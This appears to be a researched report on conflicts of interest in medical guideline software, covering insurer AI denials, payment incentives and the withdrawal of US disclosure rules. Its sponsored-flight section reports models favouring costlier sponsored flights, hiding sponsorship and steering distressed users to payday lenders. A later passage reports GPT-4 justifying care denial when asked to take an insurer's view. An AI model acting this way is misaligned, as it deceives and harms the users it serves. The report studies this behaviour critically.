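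The researchers estimated that replacing the real mix of products with the models' choices would have added $55.6 million a year to what pharmacies paid for the prescriptions in the analysis, which Wanjek puts at roughly eleven times the original total. Actual costs would probably rise by much less, because US pharmacies commonly replace a prescribed brand with its generic.

In the advertising experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no clear response to advertisements, but it was also one of the five models in Ueda's study, and those models largely favoured the same products. A model can be unaffected by a new advertisement and still have a preference from its training. Comparing answers with and without an advertisement would not reveal that preference, because it is present in both.

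### Spin in reports of trials

Medical literature that flatters a company's drug can promote it without an advertisement. Researchers call it "spin" when a paper's wording makes a trial's results look better than they are, for instance by emphasising a minor outcome when the treatment failed on the main one. About 60% of abstracts had spin in one sample of randomised trials whose main result was not statistically significant. Commercial pressure is only one cause, since academics also benefit when their findings sound positive.

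Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, tested how 22 language models respond to abstracts that make failed trials sound favourable. They used material from an earlier experiment on human experts. For that experiment, Boutron and colleagues took favourable-sounding abstracts of 30 cancer trials that had failed on their main outcomes and rewrote each one neutrally. All drug names were replaced by labels such as "treatment A", so a reader could not rely on a drug's reputation.

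One trial compared two breast cancer treatments. Its main result was a hazard ratio of 0.92 for the time until the disease got worse (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14). The interval includes 1, which means no difference, so the trial had not shown that treatment A was better. The original abstract concluded that A was "at least as effective", with results "slightly favoring" it, while the rewritten abstract concluded that A was not more effective.

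Yun and colleagues asked 22 language models to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely a treatment was to benefit patients. The models' ratings were 3.38 points higher on average when the abstract had spin, compared with 0.71 points higher for the human experts in Boutron's experiment. All 22 models were more susceptible to spin than the experts.

Some of that rise is reasonable, because the rewritten abstracts changed more than the tone. The breast cancer one added figures on deaths and on another outcome where A had shown no advantage, which should make a careful reader think less of the treatment. But the experts read the same pairs and changed their judgments much less, so the extra information cannot explain the gap between them and the models.

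When asked directly whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. But even the models that were good at spotting spin gave inflated ratings when nobody asked them to look for it. Spin also carried over into the plain-language summaries the models wrote, although other language models, not human readers, judged those summaries.

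Yun and colleagues then tried changing the prompt. They repeated the work on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, for which GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions. The table shows how much spin raised the benefit rating on average.

| What the model received | 30 cancer trials | 150 other abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| The abstract alone | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| The abstract and the model's own verdict on whether it had spin | 2.59 | 2.00 |
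| The abstract and the correct verdict | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| An instruction to look for spin first, then rate the treatment | 1.14 | Some reduction |
| Human experts, for comparison | 0.71 | Not tested |

Telling the model the right answer has little practical use, because nobody would be there to supply it in a deployed assistant. Any developer could easily add the instruction to look for spin first. That instruction removed about two thirds of the effect on the cancer trials, but it worked less well on the wider set.

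All the models in this study, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, date from 2024 or earlier, so its figures are a poor guide to current models. Omar's experiment used much newer models but tested advertisements. Models may treat these differently from journal abstracts, because the label on an advertisement is a reason for suspicion, while an abstract in a respected journal looks trustworthy.

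A guideline panel has some protection from spin because it is supposed to judge a trial by its methods and results, not by the abstract's conclusion. An assistant that answers from abstracts skips that step. Licences for the full text of journals should help if the search retrieves the results and not just the authors' summary, but Yun and colleagues did not test full articles.

### Sponsored flights

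Omar's advertisements gave the model no instructions, but a company that runs an assistant could instruct it to favour sponsors. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 23 models in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, using a flight-booking task. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything, encouraged the model to favour certain airlines that paid the booking company a commission. A user then asked for a flight, and the model could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one that cost about twice as much.

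Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Among the leading models, the rates were 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. The models recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64.1%) than to those who seemed poor (48.6%).

In another test, the user asked to book a particular flight that was not sponsored. Many models brought up a sponsored alternative anyway, and when they did, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, times or stopovers. As in the drug experiment, the bias lay in what the models recommended and left out.

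When instructed to serve only the customer, most models recommended sponsored flights less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended them more often, in many cases over 90% of the time.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on 12 models. Two of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, were among the original 23, and the other ten were open-weight models, which anyone can download. The general pattern held. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%, and all ten did so more often for wealthier users. GPT-4o's rate, 45%, was well below the one Maier and colleagues had inferred from the original paper, and they suspect that OpenAI had changed the model since.

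The replication also exposed a weakness in the method, which relied on language models rather than people to decide whether each answer recommended the sponsored flight. When Maier and colleagues had three different models grade the same 1,000 answers, the share graded as recommending it was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the model. Grades varied even more on whether an answer had concealed the sponsorship. These studies are therefore better evidence that models favour sponsors than of how often they do it.

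Maier and colleagues found an easy defence for users. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table and then the cheapest acceptable flight, the open-weight models' rate fell from 46.9% to 1.0%, and the two OpenAI models' fell from 53% to zero. The paper's title attributes most of the effect to the table, but the request also told the model which criterion to use. Asking for the cheapest flight on an acceptable schedule, without a table, cut the open-weight rate to 2.4%.

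Jeannot suggests that doctors do something similar by asking an assistant what the alternatives are and why it recommends one of them. This is sensible, but doctors seldom have a criterion as simple as the lowest fare, so the flight results do not show how well it would work.

Sponsorship also led models to recommend harmful services. Both teams described a user in financial trouble to a model whose system prompt encouraged it to promote payday lenders, which make very expensive short-term loans. GPT-5.1 recommended one in 71% of trials in the original study. In the replication, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o did so in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models in 958 of 1,000. The replication team counted any answer that named a lender as a recommendation, including the rare ones that warned against it.

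Taken with Omar's results, this suggests that the source of the pressure matters. An advertisement moved models among good options, while an instruction from the company running the service also moved them towards a bad one. But the experiments also differ in subject, so the comparison is only suggestive. The Practice Fusion case resembles the flight experiments more than the advertising one, since the company that ran the software built in the bias.

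### Why flights are weak evidence about medicine

In the flight experiments, the two flights differed mainly in price, so the better choice for the user was obvious. Drugs differ in benefits, side effects and interactions with a patient's other medicines, and these differences may affect a model's recommendation more than a sponsor's wishes do. But a harder choice also makes it easier for a sponsor to influence the answer, because almost any preference can be defended. Those experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

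Developers also train models to take particular care with health questions, which could make them more resistant to commercial bias there than when selling travel. A doctor often knows the usual treatment and may notice an odd suggestion, though less reliably outside their own specialty, while a traveller may not know what a fare should be.

The booking company in the experiment also had to instruct the model to favour its sponsors. OpenEvidence promises that advertisers do not influence its answers, and nobody has shown that any current medical assistant has such an instruction. But the flight studies show that many models would follow one if a company wrote it.

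Experiments on a bare model may also fail to show how a finished product behaves. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of 1,536 answers to shopping questions, compared chatbots with the programming interfaces that researchers and software companies use to reach the same companies' models. For the same question, the ChatGPT website and its programming interface shared on average only 12% of their source websites, and Gemini's shared 14.8%. The recommended products also often changed when the auditors repeated a request. A medical assistant adds its own document collection, search and instructions, so its answers could be more or less biased than the underlying model's.

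### Conflicts declared by a guideline's authors

These experiments changed an advertisement, the wording of an abstract or an operator's instructions. None changed the financial conflicts that a guideline panel declared, so they do not show whether a language model gives less weight to a recommendation when the panel had industry ties.

Researchers could test this by giving a model the same recommendation with two different declarations of interest, one in which the panel members report no ties and one in which most report fees from the drug's maker. If the answer stays equally firm, the model is ignoring the conflict. If it becomes more cautious, the researchers would still have to decide how much caution is justified, because the evidence that such ties change guidelines is uncertain.

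Yun's results give some reason to expect a model to ignore the declaration of interests unless told to consider it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified spin almost perfectly, yet spin still raised its ratings, and models did better when the prompt made them look for spin before judging the treatment. A declaration of interests is probably harder to use, because it does not show which sentence of the guideline, if any, the money affected.

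Even a model that took conflicts of interest into account would need the declarations in its input. A search that selects passages matching a treatment question will tend to return the recommendation without the declarations, which are usually in a separate section or a supplement.

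## Which other interests can a guideline tool serve?

Drug makers gain when clinical software recommends their products. Insurers, hospitals and governments also build, buy or control such software, and each can gain from a different kind of advice. The best-documented cases involve insurers, whose tools help decide whether a plan will pay for care that a doctor has recommended.

### How coverage criteria differ from guidelines

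Coverage criteria set the conditions under which a health plan will pay for care that a guideline recommends. Insurers often base these criteria on guidelines, but they can add limits based on cost and require proof that the patient meets each condition. An insurer may refuse to pay for a treatment the patient qualifies for under the guideline because the patient's notes do not mention an earlier course of physiotherapy.

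Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, sets out many of its coverage criteria in national and local "coverage determinations". GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, describes these as evidence-based requirements and limits for particular services. Coverage determinations rank above guidelines in WISeR, a pilot that uses AI to review requests for treatment. The *WISeR Model Participant Guide*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, tells reviewers who discuss a refusal with a doctor to put the coverage determination first and allows them to consult specialty societies' guidelines if they need more clarity.

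A coverage tool can therefore apply its own rules perfectly and still contradict a guideline. This is sometimes justified, because an insurer has good reason to question a recommendation that rests on weak evidence or comes from a panel with industry ties. But the insurer also saves money when it questions a sound recommendation.

The saving is most direct in Medicare Advantage, where private insurers receive a set sum for each member and keep much of what they do not spend on care. Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that 99% of members belong to plans that require prior authorisation (approval in advance) for some services. The law firm's summary also reports that 84% of surveyed insurers used AI or machine learning for tasks such as prior authorisation and fraud detection.

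### The nH Predict lawsuit

UnitedHealth, the largest seller of Medicare Advantage plans, uses a program called nH Predict to estimate how many days a patient will need in rehabilitation after a hospital stay. It acquired the program in 2020 by buying the developer, naviHealth, for more than $1 billion. The estimate is a forecast, not a clinical recommendation, since a patient with complications may need far longer than the program predicts.

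In November 2023, the families of two deceased members filed a lawsuit alleging that UnitedHealth used the forecasts to override doctors and cut off payment for care. According to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, the plaintiffs say that refusals left them with costs of up to $70,000 and that the company disciplined or fired employees who deviated from the program's projections.

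Much of this comes from an investigation by the health news outlet STAT. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* summarises its central claim, that managers set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide. If the goal applied to each patient, staff would have had less than five hours' leeway on a 20-day forecast, and the prediction would in practice have been a rule. If it applied to an average across many patients, staff would have had more freedom.

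On 13 February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith (Becker's Payer Issues, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). Both concern whether UnitedHealth kept its promises to members, including promises about how it would decide their insurance claims. The court could settle that question without deciding whether the forecasts were accurate.

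The case has since moved slowly. In March 2026 a magistrate judge granted, fully or partly, six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of document requests, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. In August UnitedHealth asked to add a "filed-rate" defence, based on the doctrine that courts should not award damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs argue that the refusals caused members to overpay for their insurance. Their *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) objects that UnitedHealth's request came more than a year late.

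UnitedHealth filed a new answer to the complaint on 4 September. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had given the plaintiffs until mid-September to submit expert evidence for a class action. The allegations about how UnitedHealth used the program remain unproven.

### How WISeR pays its contractors

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) pilot began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and should run until the end of 2031. It covers traditional Medicare, where the government pays for each service and has seldom required approval in advance. For 13 services, including steroid injections in the spine and some skin substitutes for chronic wounds, doctors in those states must now either get approval in advance or have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays it. Six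 technology companies do the reviewing.

CMS pays the regional contractors that normally check Medicare claims what the reviews cost them, but it pays WISeR companies a share of the spending they prevent. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the payment for refusing a request starts from Medicare's average spending on that service in the region. CMS then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the quality of the company's work. The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026), filed by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, puts the company's share at up to 20% of the savings.

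Suppose Medicare typically spends $5,000 on a service and the company's share is 20%. Leaving the discount aside, the company earns $1,000 if it refuses the service and the refusal isn't overturned, and nothing if it approves the service.

CMS has built in several checks. A clinician must review every refusal, and doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like. The company pays for each new review, receives only one payment per patient for a given service, and earns nothing if a refusal is overturned. Careless refusals therefore cost the company money if doctors contest them.

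However, the company is still paid for a wrong refusal if nobody contests it and no audit catches it. The clinician who reviews the refusal also works for the company. Records EFF published in September show that a low quality score reduces payments by only 5% to 10%. A company that lost the full 10% would still earn more if its extra refusals raised the number it was paid for by more than about 11%. CMS can also withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot, which may be a stronger deterrent.

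The case for reviewing these services is reasonable. *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (AcademyHealth and Yaver, 2026) criticizes WISeR but acknowledges the argument that paying for each service can encourage unnecessary care. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* found that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes ranged from $143 per person in Ohio to $674 in Oklahoma, because of differences in both use and price. Differences in patients' wounds are unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

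### What the WISeR records show

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for documents about the pilot. About 1,000 pages released in September showed that two companies had refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, refused more requests than it approved. CMS tells companies to answer within three days, but one request had waited 83 days.

A second release on 27 October added more than 800 pages (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*). It included letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March, which Hanson describes in the Newsweek article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. Genzeon had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter in New Jersey, and Zyter had sent no decision letters in Arizona. CMS told Virtix, which covers Washington, that its "denial patterns"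 raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance. CMS also threatened to withhold payment from Innovaccer, whose online portal in Ohio had missed an extended deadline.

Genzeon accepted responsibility, and Zyter blamed technical problems and a late start. Poor preparation explains much of the trouble. Before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software worked. It gave up any payment for refusals in the meantime, which a company set only on refusing care would not have done.

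Doctors and hospitals have reported harm to patients, and some told CMS that patients were in severe pain while they waited. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, found similar complaints among doctors and patients. In an April survey that Hanson cites, 16 Washington hospitals reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks, when patients had previously had the procedure within about two. Hospitals also have an interest in the outcome, because they lose income when procedures are delayed or refused. The CMS letters do not show whether any patient lost medically necessary care.

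The most quoted figures on the AI itself come from Texas, where officials said that companies approved 62% of requests at first and 84% after human review. The figures appeared in press reports in March, not in the released records. At those rates, 38 of every 100 requests failed the first review, and 22 of those later succeeded. The first review may have been too strict, or doctors may have supplied missing paperwork in between. WISeR covers only services that CMS chose because it suspected waste, so its approval rate is expected to be lower than the rate of more than 92% in Medicare Advantage, which EFF uses as a comparison.

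The records released so far are good evidence about the payment rules and the delays. They show little about how the companies' AI systems reach a recommendation, so they are weak evidence about whether the software is biased towards refusal.

Congress has not settled WISeR's future. In June a House committee approved a ban on funding the pilot, but the bill containing it stalled. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot running expires on 11 December 2026.

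### Hospitals and billable care

A hospital paid for each service has the opposite interest from an insurer. Kenneth Mandl, who directs the computational health informatics programme at Boston Children's Hospital, has described one way that software could serve that interest, which is to shift the threshold for a biomarker, a measurable sign of health or disease such as blood sugar level. Because many patients are close to the threshold, a small shift can bring in a large group who then need further billable tests, visits and drugs.

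Palmer (2025) reported that Mandl coined the word "biomarkup" for commercial influence on how people create, adopt and interpret biomarkers. The idea came from a test for whether a patient needed a particular drug, which Mandl realised could also increase the drug's sales. Mandl later extended the argument to AI in *NEJM AI*, writing that it was easy to imagine billing tools that raise a hospital's income by "nudging clinicians toward more lucrative care pathways".

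The developer could train the tool to flag possible kidney disease at a slightly milder test result, or choose between two versions of an alert by how much each one earned. Neither would require inserting a false statement. Staff might sincerely believe the higher-earning version is better, since it would also find more patients.

Evidence supports parts of this argument. Practice Fusion sold a drug maker influence over an alert, so at least one software vendor has tuned clinical advice for money. Trials of default orders show that small changes to a screen can alter what doctors order. Regional differences in spending on skin substitutes suggest that billing depends on more than medical need. But none of this shows that a hospital or its vendor has tuned an AI tool to raise billing, so that part of the argument remains a prediction.

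Bias toward hospital income would also be hard to prove. A tool that finds overlooked kidney disease raises billing and may help the patient, so higher income after a hospital installs the software is not enough to show bias. Researchers would need to know whether the additional patients it identified benefited, and whether the hospital had rejected a version that served them equally well but earned less.

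### Governments and the vaccine schedule

Governments write guidelines and choose the members of some panels, so a change of policy can affect what guideline software recommends without any payment. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the CDC, the federal public health agency, on vaccines. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 of its members and appointed replacements, among them critics of vaccine policy. He justified this by accusing the old committee of conflicts of interest with drug companies, a concern meant to protect guidelines from commercial influence.

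Federal advice then moved away from that of the medical societies. In December 2025 the new committee voted to end the recommendation that all newborns receive a hepatitis B vaccine, leaving the choice to parents and doctors when the mother has tested negative for the virus. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children. The American Academy of Pediatrics, which had long issued a schedule jointly with the CDC, published its own, which kept the newborn dose. Several states also began issuing their own advice.

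In March 2026, in a case brought by the Academy and other groups, a federal judge in Massachusetts suspended the January schedule and the new members' appointments and votes. A program that automatically followed the federal position could have changed its advice on newborns in December and changed it back in the spring, although the trials had not changed.

Someone has to decide what the software does for a newborn whose mother tested negative. If the hospital follows the Academy, the newborn order set can have the vaccine already selected. If it follows the December advice, the vaccine stays unselected until a doctor has talked to the parents. If the hospital leaves the decision to the vendor, the vendor must still choose one of the two schedules. The CDC publishes its schedule in a form that programmers can build into software, which makes the federal version easier to adopt.

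A guideline assistant can show both schedules and explain why they differ, which is more honest than presenting either as settled. But giving them equal space would suggest that the evidence for both is equally good. The developer still has to examine how each body reached its advice, including whether it reviewed the trials systematically and who chose its members.

### Comparing the pressures

| Who has the interest | What they gain from | Evidence that it has affected software |
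|---|---|---|
| Drug maker | More use of its own product | Strong: Purdue paid for an opioid alert |
| Insurer paid a set sum per member | Less spending on care | Disputed: the nH Predict allegations |
| Contractor paid a share of savings | Refusals that nobody overturns | The payment rules are documented, but their effect on decisions is not |
| Hospital paid per service | More billable tests, diagnoses and procedures | Indirect: Mandl's argument about AI is a prediction |
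| Government | Depends on its policy and budget | Federal vaccine advice changed, and builders had to choose a schedule |

These tendencies have exceptions. Medicare Advantage pays insurers more for sicker members, so an insurer can profit from recording more diagnoses while paying for less treatment. A drug maker may want less use of a rival's product. A hospital that receives a fixed budget for a group of patients gains from providing less care.

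Opposing pressures, such as a drug maker's promotion and an insurer's refusals, may cancel out in total spending but not for patients. Suppose promotion leads doctors to prescribe a drug to 100 patients, of whom 60 need it, and an insurer then refuses 40 of the requests without regard to need. Sixty patients get the drug, which is the right total, but on average 24 of them do not need it, and 24 others who do need it go without.

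The same language model can serve patients or insurers. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) describes a case presented by Isaac Kohane, a biomedical informatics professor at Harvard. When asked to take the perspective of an insurance representative, GPT-4 gave a scientific rationale for refusing care, although the patient and the facts were unchanged. This is one demonstration with an older model, but it shows that a company might need to change only one line of the instructions to change whose interests the model serves.

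Most conflict-of-interest rules for guidelines cover payments from drug and device companies, so they miss many other interests. An employee who writes an insurer's coverage criteria, or an engineer whose bonus depends on a hospital's income, may have no such payments to declare. Removing everyone with industry ties from a guideline panel would leave both incentives in place. A ban on drug advertisements would not affect a contractor's share of savings, and the anti-kickback law used against Practice Fusion targets payments for recommending a purchase, not for refusing one.

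Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Nevada now limit insurers' use of AI to refuse care without human review, according to Crowell & Moring. Human review protects patients from an unchecked program, but a reviewer who works for the insurer is not independent of its interest in spending less. The laws also do not address tools that recommend too much care.

A broader rule would require identifying who gains from each possible answer, in any industry. US certification rules came closer by requiring health-record vendors to show who had funded a predictive tool, but that requirement ends on 28 December 2026, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) notes.

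## What can disclosure do for AI tools?

Guideline bodies rely on disclosure more than on any other safeguard against conflicts of interest. Authors state who has paid them, and readers decide how far to trust the advice. For software, disclosure would mean telling doctors which guideline an answer is based on, who paid its authors, and who pays for the tool. Disclosure seems to help busy readers less than it helps the people who appoint panels, buy software or investigate companies. The United States has long required certified health record systems to offer a basic form of it. A much fuller requirement for AI and other predictive tools took effect in January 2025, but the government will drop it on 28 December 2026.

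### How guideline authors declare their ties

Most guideline bodies ask panel members to fill in a disclosure form before work starts. A common one, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, covers grants, fees, shares and patents over the previous 36 months. The body then publishes a summary in the guideline or a supplement. The system depends on people reporting their own income accurately.

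A 2010 US law requires drug and device makers to report nearly every payment to a physician or teaching hospital, from research grants to lunches. CMS publishes the reports in Open Payments, a searchable public database with records from August 2013 onward.

Two studies in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2018 compared guideline authors' declarations with the database. *Prevalence of Financial Conflicts of Interest Among Authors of Clinical Practice Guidelines Related to High-Revenue Medications*, by Khan, Scaffidi and colleagues, examined 18 guidelines covering ten high-revenue drugs. Of the 160 authors, 91 (57%) had received money from a company selling one of the ten drugs, and 41 of them had not declared it. *Evaluation of Industry Relationships Among Authors of Clinical Practice Guidelines in Gastroenterology*, by Combs, Scott and colleagues, found that 53% of 83 authors had received industry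 payments, and that declarations often disagreed with the database.

A mismatch does not prove that an author hid anything. Authors may forget to report a lunch or think it too small to matter, companies make mistakes in their reports, and the form and the database may cover different periods. But Khan and colleagues counted payments from companies whose drugs were at stake, so the mismatches in their sample are hard to explain as irrelevant payments. More recent counts for obesity guidelines and Spanish guidelines, described earlier, showed similar mismatches.

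The RIGHT-COI&F checklist, published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2024, is meant to make declarations more useful. It has 27 items, 18 on conflicts of interest and 9 on funding. Guideline writers should explain how they collected and judged members' interests, what they did about each conflict, who funded the guideline and what part the funder played. The funding items could reveal organisational conflicts that no personal form would show, such as Eli Lilly's payments to the Surviving Sepsis Campaign. But the checklist covers only reporting, so a panel made up entirely of drug company consultants could satisfy all 27 items, as could one whose members had left payments off their forms.

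These disclosure tools also miss most payments involving software companies. Open Payments covers payments to clinicians and teaching hospitals, so it would not have included Purdue's payments to Practice Fusion. It also would not include a drug maker's advertising contract with a guideline assistant, or the licence fee that the assistant's developer pays a medical society.

### How disclosure affects advisers

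Having to disclose a conflict of interest may make people behave better, because others can see it, or worse, as the best-known experiment found. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked students to estimate the value of coins in jars. "Estimators" saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate guesses. "Advisers" could study the jar up close, knew it held between $10 and $30, and each sent an estimator a suggested value.

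Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, while others had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the estimator guessed high. The researchers told only some estimators about the conflict.

| Adviser's pay | Average value suggested by advisers | Average guess by estimators |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded accuracy | $16.50 | $14.20 |
| Rewarded high guesses, not disclosed | $20.20 | $16.80 |
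| Rewarded high guesses, disclosed | $24.20 | $18.10 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated by about $4 more when the estimators knew about the conflict. The estimators discounted the advice, but by too little, so their guesses still rose by more than a dollar. The researchers suggested that advisers may have raised their figures to offset the discounting they expected, or may have felt that a warning made exaggeration fair.

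The experiment used strangers and coins, and advisers had no professional reputation to protect. Later results are more mixed. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to take on a conflict, and more avoided the conflict when they would have to disclose it. Sah's *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* (2019) found that disclosure could reduce bias in settings where advisers are expected to put the client first, as in medicine.

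Evidence from actual prescribing also favours disclosure. Massachusetts introduced a payment disclosure law in 2009. *Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) compared doctors near the state's border with doctors just across it and found that prescriptions fell in all three drug classes studied: statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics. Other differences between states could explain part of the change, though comparing neighbouring counties removes many of them.

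Disclosure may ease the consciences of the managers who run an AI tool, even though the program itself has none. A company that has labelled its advertisements and published its funding may feel freer to place an advertisement beside a treatment answer because doctors have been warned. This is a guess by analogy with the coin experiment. The opposite effect is also plausible, since a company that had to list its drug-maker income next to every answer might decide to earn less of it.

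### How disclosure affects readers

Doctors react to funding statements when they notice them. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim and colleagues sent 503 US internists abstracts describing trials of invented drugs, and 269 responded. The abstracts varied in how rigorous the trial was and in whether they listed a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), or no one as the funder. The odds that a doctor would prescribe the drug were about half as high with company funding as with NIH funding (odds ratio 0.52).

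The doctors gave industry trials less credit whether the methods were strong or weak. If disclosure lowers trust in a good industry trial as much as in a bad one, it replaces one error with another, and some patients may miss a drug that works.

In a larger test in a real setting, *Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review*, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) randomly decided whether reviewers at an emergency medicine journal would see authors' conflict-of-interest declarations. Across 1,480 manuscripts and 3,041 reviews, the declarations made no measurable difference to the scores. These reviewers had the whole paper and the job of finding fault with it, while the internists in the earlier study had only a short abstract, in which the funder stood out, and no real patient depended on their answer.

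A doctor using a guideline assistant sees a short text, as the internists did. But the doctor also has other things to attend to, like the journal's reviewers, and a patient may be waiting. It is hard to predict from these studies whether doctors would leave a disclosure label unread or be put off good advice by it.

Disclosure by software avoids the pressure to comply that disclosure creates between people. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advisers less after the advisers revealed a conflict of interest, yet became more likely to follow their advice, because refusing would have implied that the adviser was dishonest. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else or when people could decide in private. A doctor reading a label on a screen decides in private and has no adviser to offend.

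### The US label for clinical software

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies health-record software. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. In 2021, 96% of hospitals and 78% of physicians had certified software.

ONC has long required certified electronic health records to let users look up "source attributes", which are basic facts about a decision-support tool. ONC's *Decision Support Interventions (DSI) and Predictive Models* (2023) lists the older attributes as the citation, the developer, the funding source, and details of the release or revision. They apply to what ONC calls evidence-based tools, such as an alert that prompts a doctor to consider a statin for a patient with diabetes. These attributes are the closest software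 rules have come to a guideline's declaration of interests, although they include the tool's funding source but not the ties of the panel that wrote the recommendation.

In January 2024, ONC expanded the scheme with a rule known as HTI-1, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024). The rule covered "predictive" tools, which get their output from an algorithm or a trained model, such as a sepsis alert that calculates a patient's risk. From January 2025, users had to be able to see 31 attributes of such a tool, including who built and paid for it, which patients it was meant for, what data it had learned from, how well it worked and who would maintain it. ONC and the press called this a "model card", a machine learning term for a standard description of a model.

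HTI-1 kept separate lists for evidence-based and predictive tools, as ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) explains. Vendors also had to manage the risks of any predictive tools they supplied and publish a summary of how they did so.

The scheme had two large gaps. A vendor had to provide the information only for tools it supplied as part of its own product, so a hospital that added another company's model might find the fields empty. The rule also applied only to certified records, so it did not cover a doctor's use of OpenEvidence in a browser.

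A funding field also depends on vendors filling it in honestly. Certified records already had to offer the older lookup when Practice Fusion switched on its opioid alert in 2016, but the lookup did not reveal the company's deal with Purdue.

### Why the government withdrew the model card

In December 2025, ONC (2025) proposed removing every source attribute, for both kinds of tool, along with the risk-management duty. One reason was that vendors had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information. After almost a year, ONC also knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened or changed an attribute. It had predicted that better choices among sepsis tools would save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it had seen no sign of the savings.

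ONC also accepted the vendors' complaint that they faced strict requirements while other technology companies selling similar AI did not. Finally, President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order on AI cited in HTI-1, and a new order required agencies to remove rules that hindered American leadership in AI.

The evidence that nobody reads the labels is weaker than it sounds. ONC's source for the claim about clinicians was a letter from the EHR Association, the trade group of the companies that have to produce the labels. The association has an organisational conflict of interest, though it may still be right. ONC also cited the absence of published reports, but a hospital committee that reads a label and rejects a tool has little reason to publish its decision. A year was also a short time to expect savings from sepsis care.

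The complaint about uneven treatment is fair and the best of the reasons, because a rule that burdens record vendors and exempts everyone else may push AI tools towards companies with no disclosure duties. Extending the duty to those companies would have answered the complaint equally well, but ONC replied that it lacks the legal authority to do so.

ONC published its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, the rule removes the 31 predictive attributes and the duty to manage risk. ONC's stated reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and federal rules against discrimination. The health department expects the whole rule to save about $1.55 billion. The EHR Association (2026) was "pleased" that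 ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations.

A large majority of commenters opposed removing the model card. Some argued that ONC had judged it by its usefulness to the wrong readers. It was meant less for doctors treating patients than for the staff who buy software, approve it and investigate when it goes wrong. These staff have time to read 31 fields, and they can refuse a product. The experiments support this objection, since they give little reason to expect that a statement a doctor sees in passing will have much effect. A buyer who asks about funding, however, can act on the answer before any patient is affected.

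The older attributes matter most for guideline software, because they cover the ordinary alerts that hospitals build from guidelines. The December proposal would have removed them too. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification* (Landi, 2026) reports that the final rule is much narrower, with ONC removing 14 of its 60 certification criteria instead of the planned 34. The proposal is therefore a poor guide to whether the final rule removed the older attributes, and Nonalgorithmic's account mentions only the predictive ones. A hospital that relies on the citation, developer, funder and revision date should check the regulation before assuming that vendors must still supply them.

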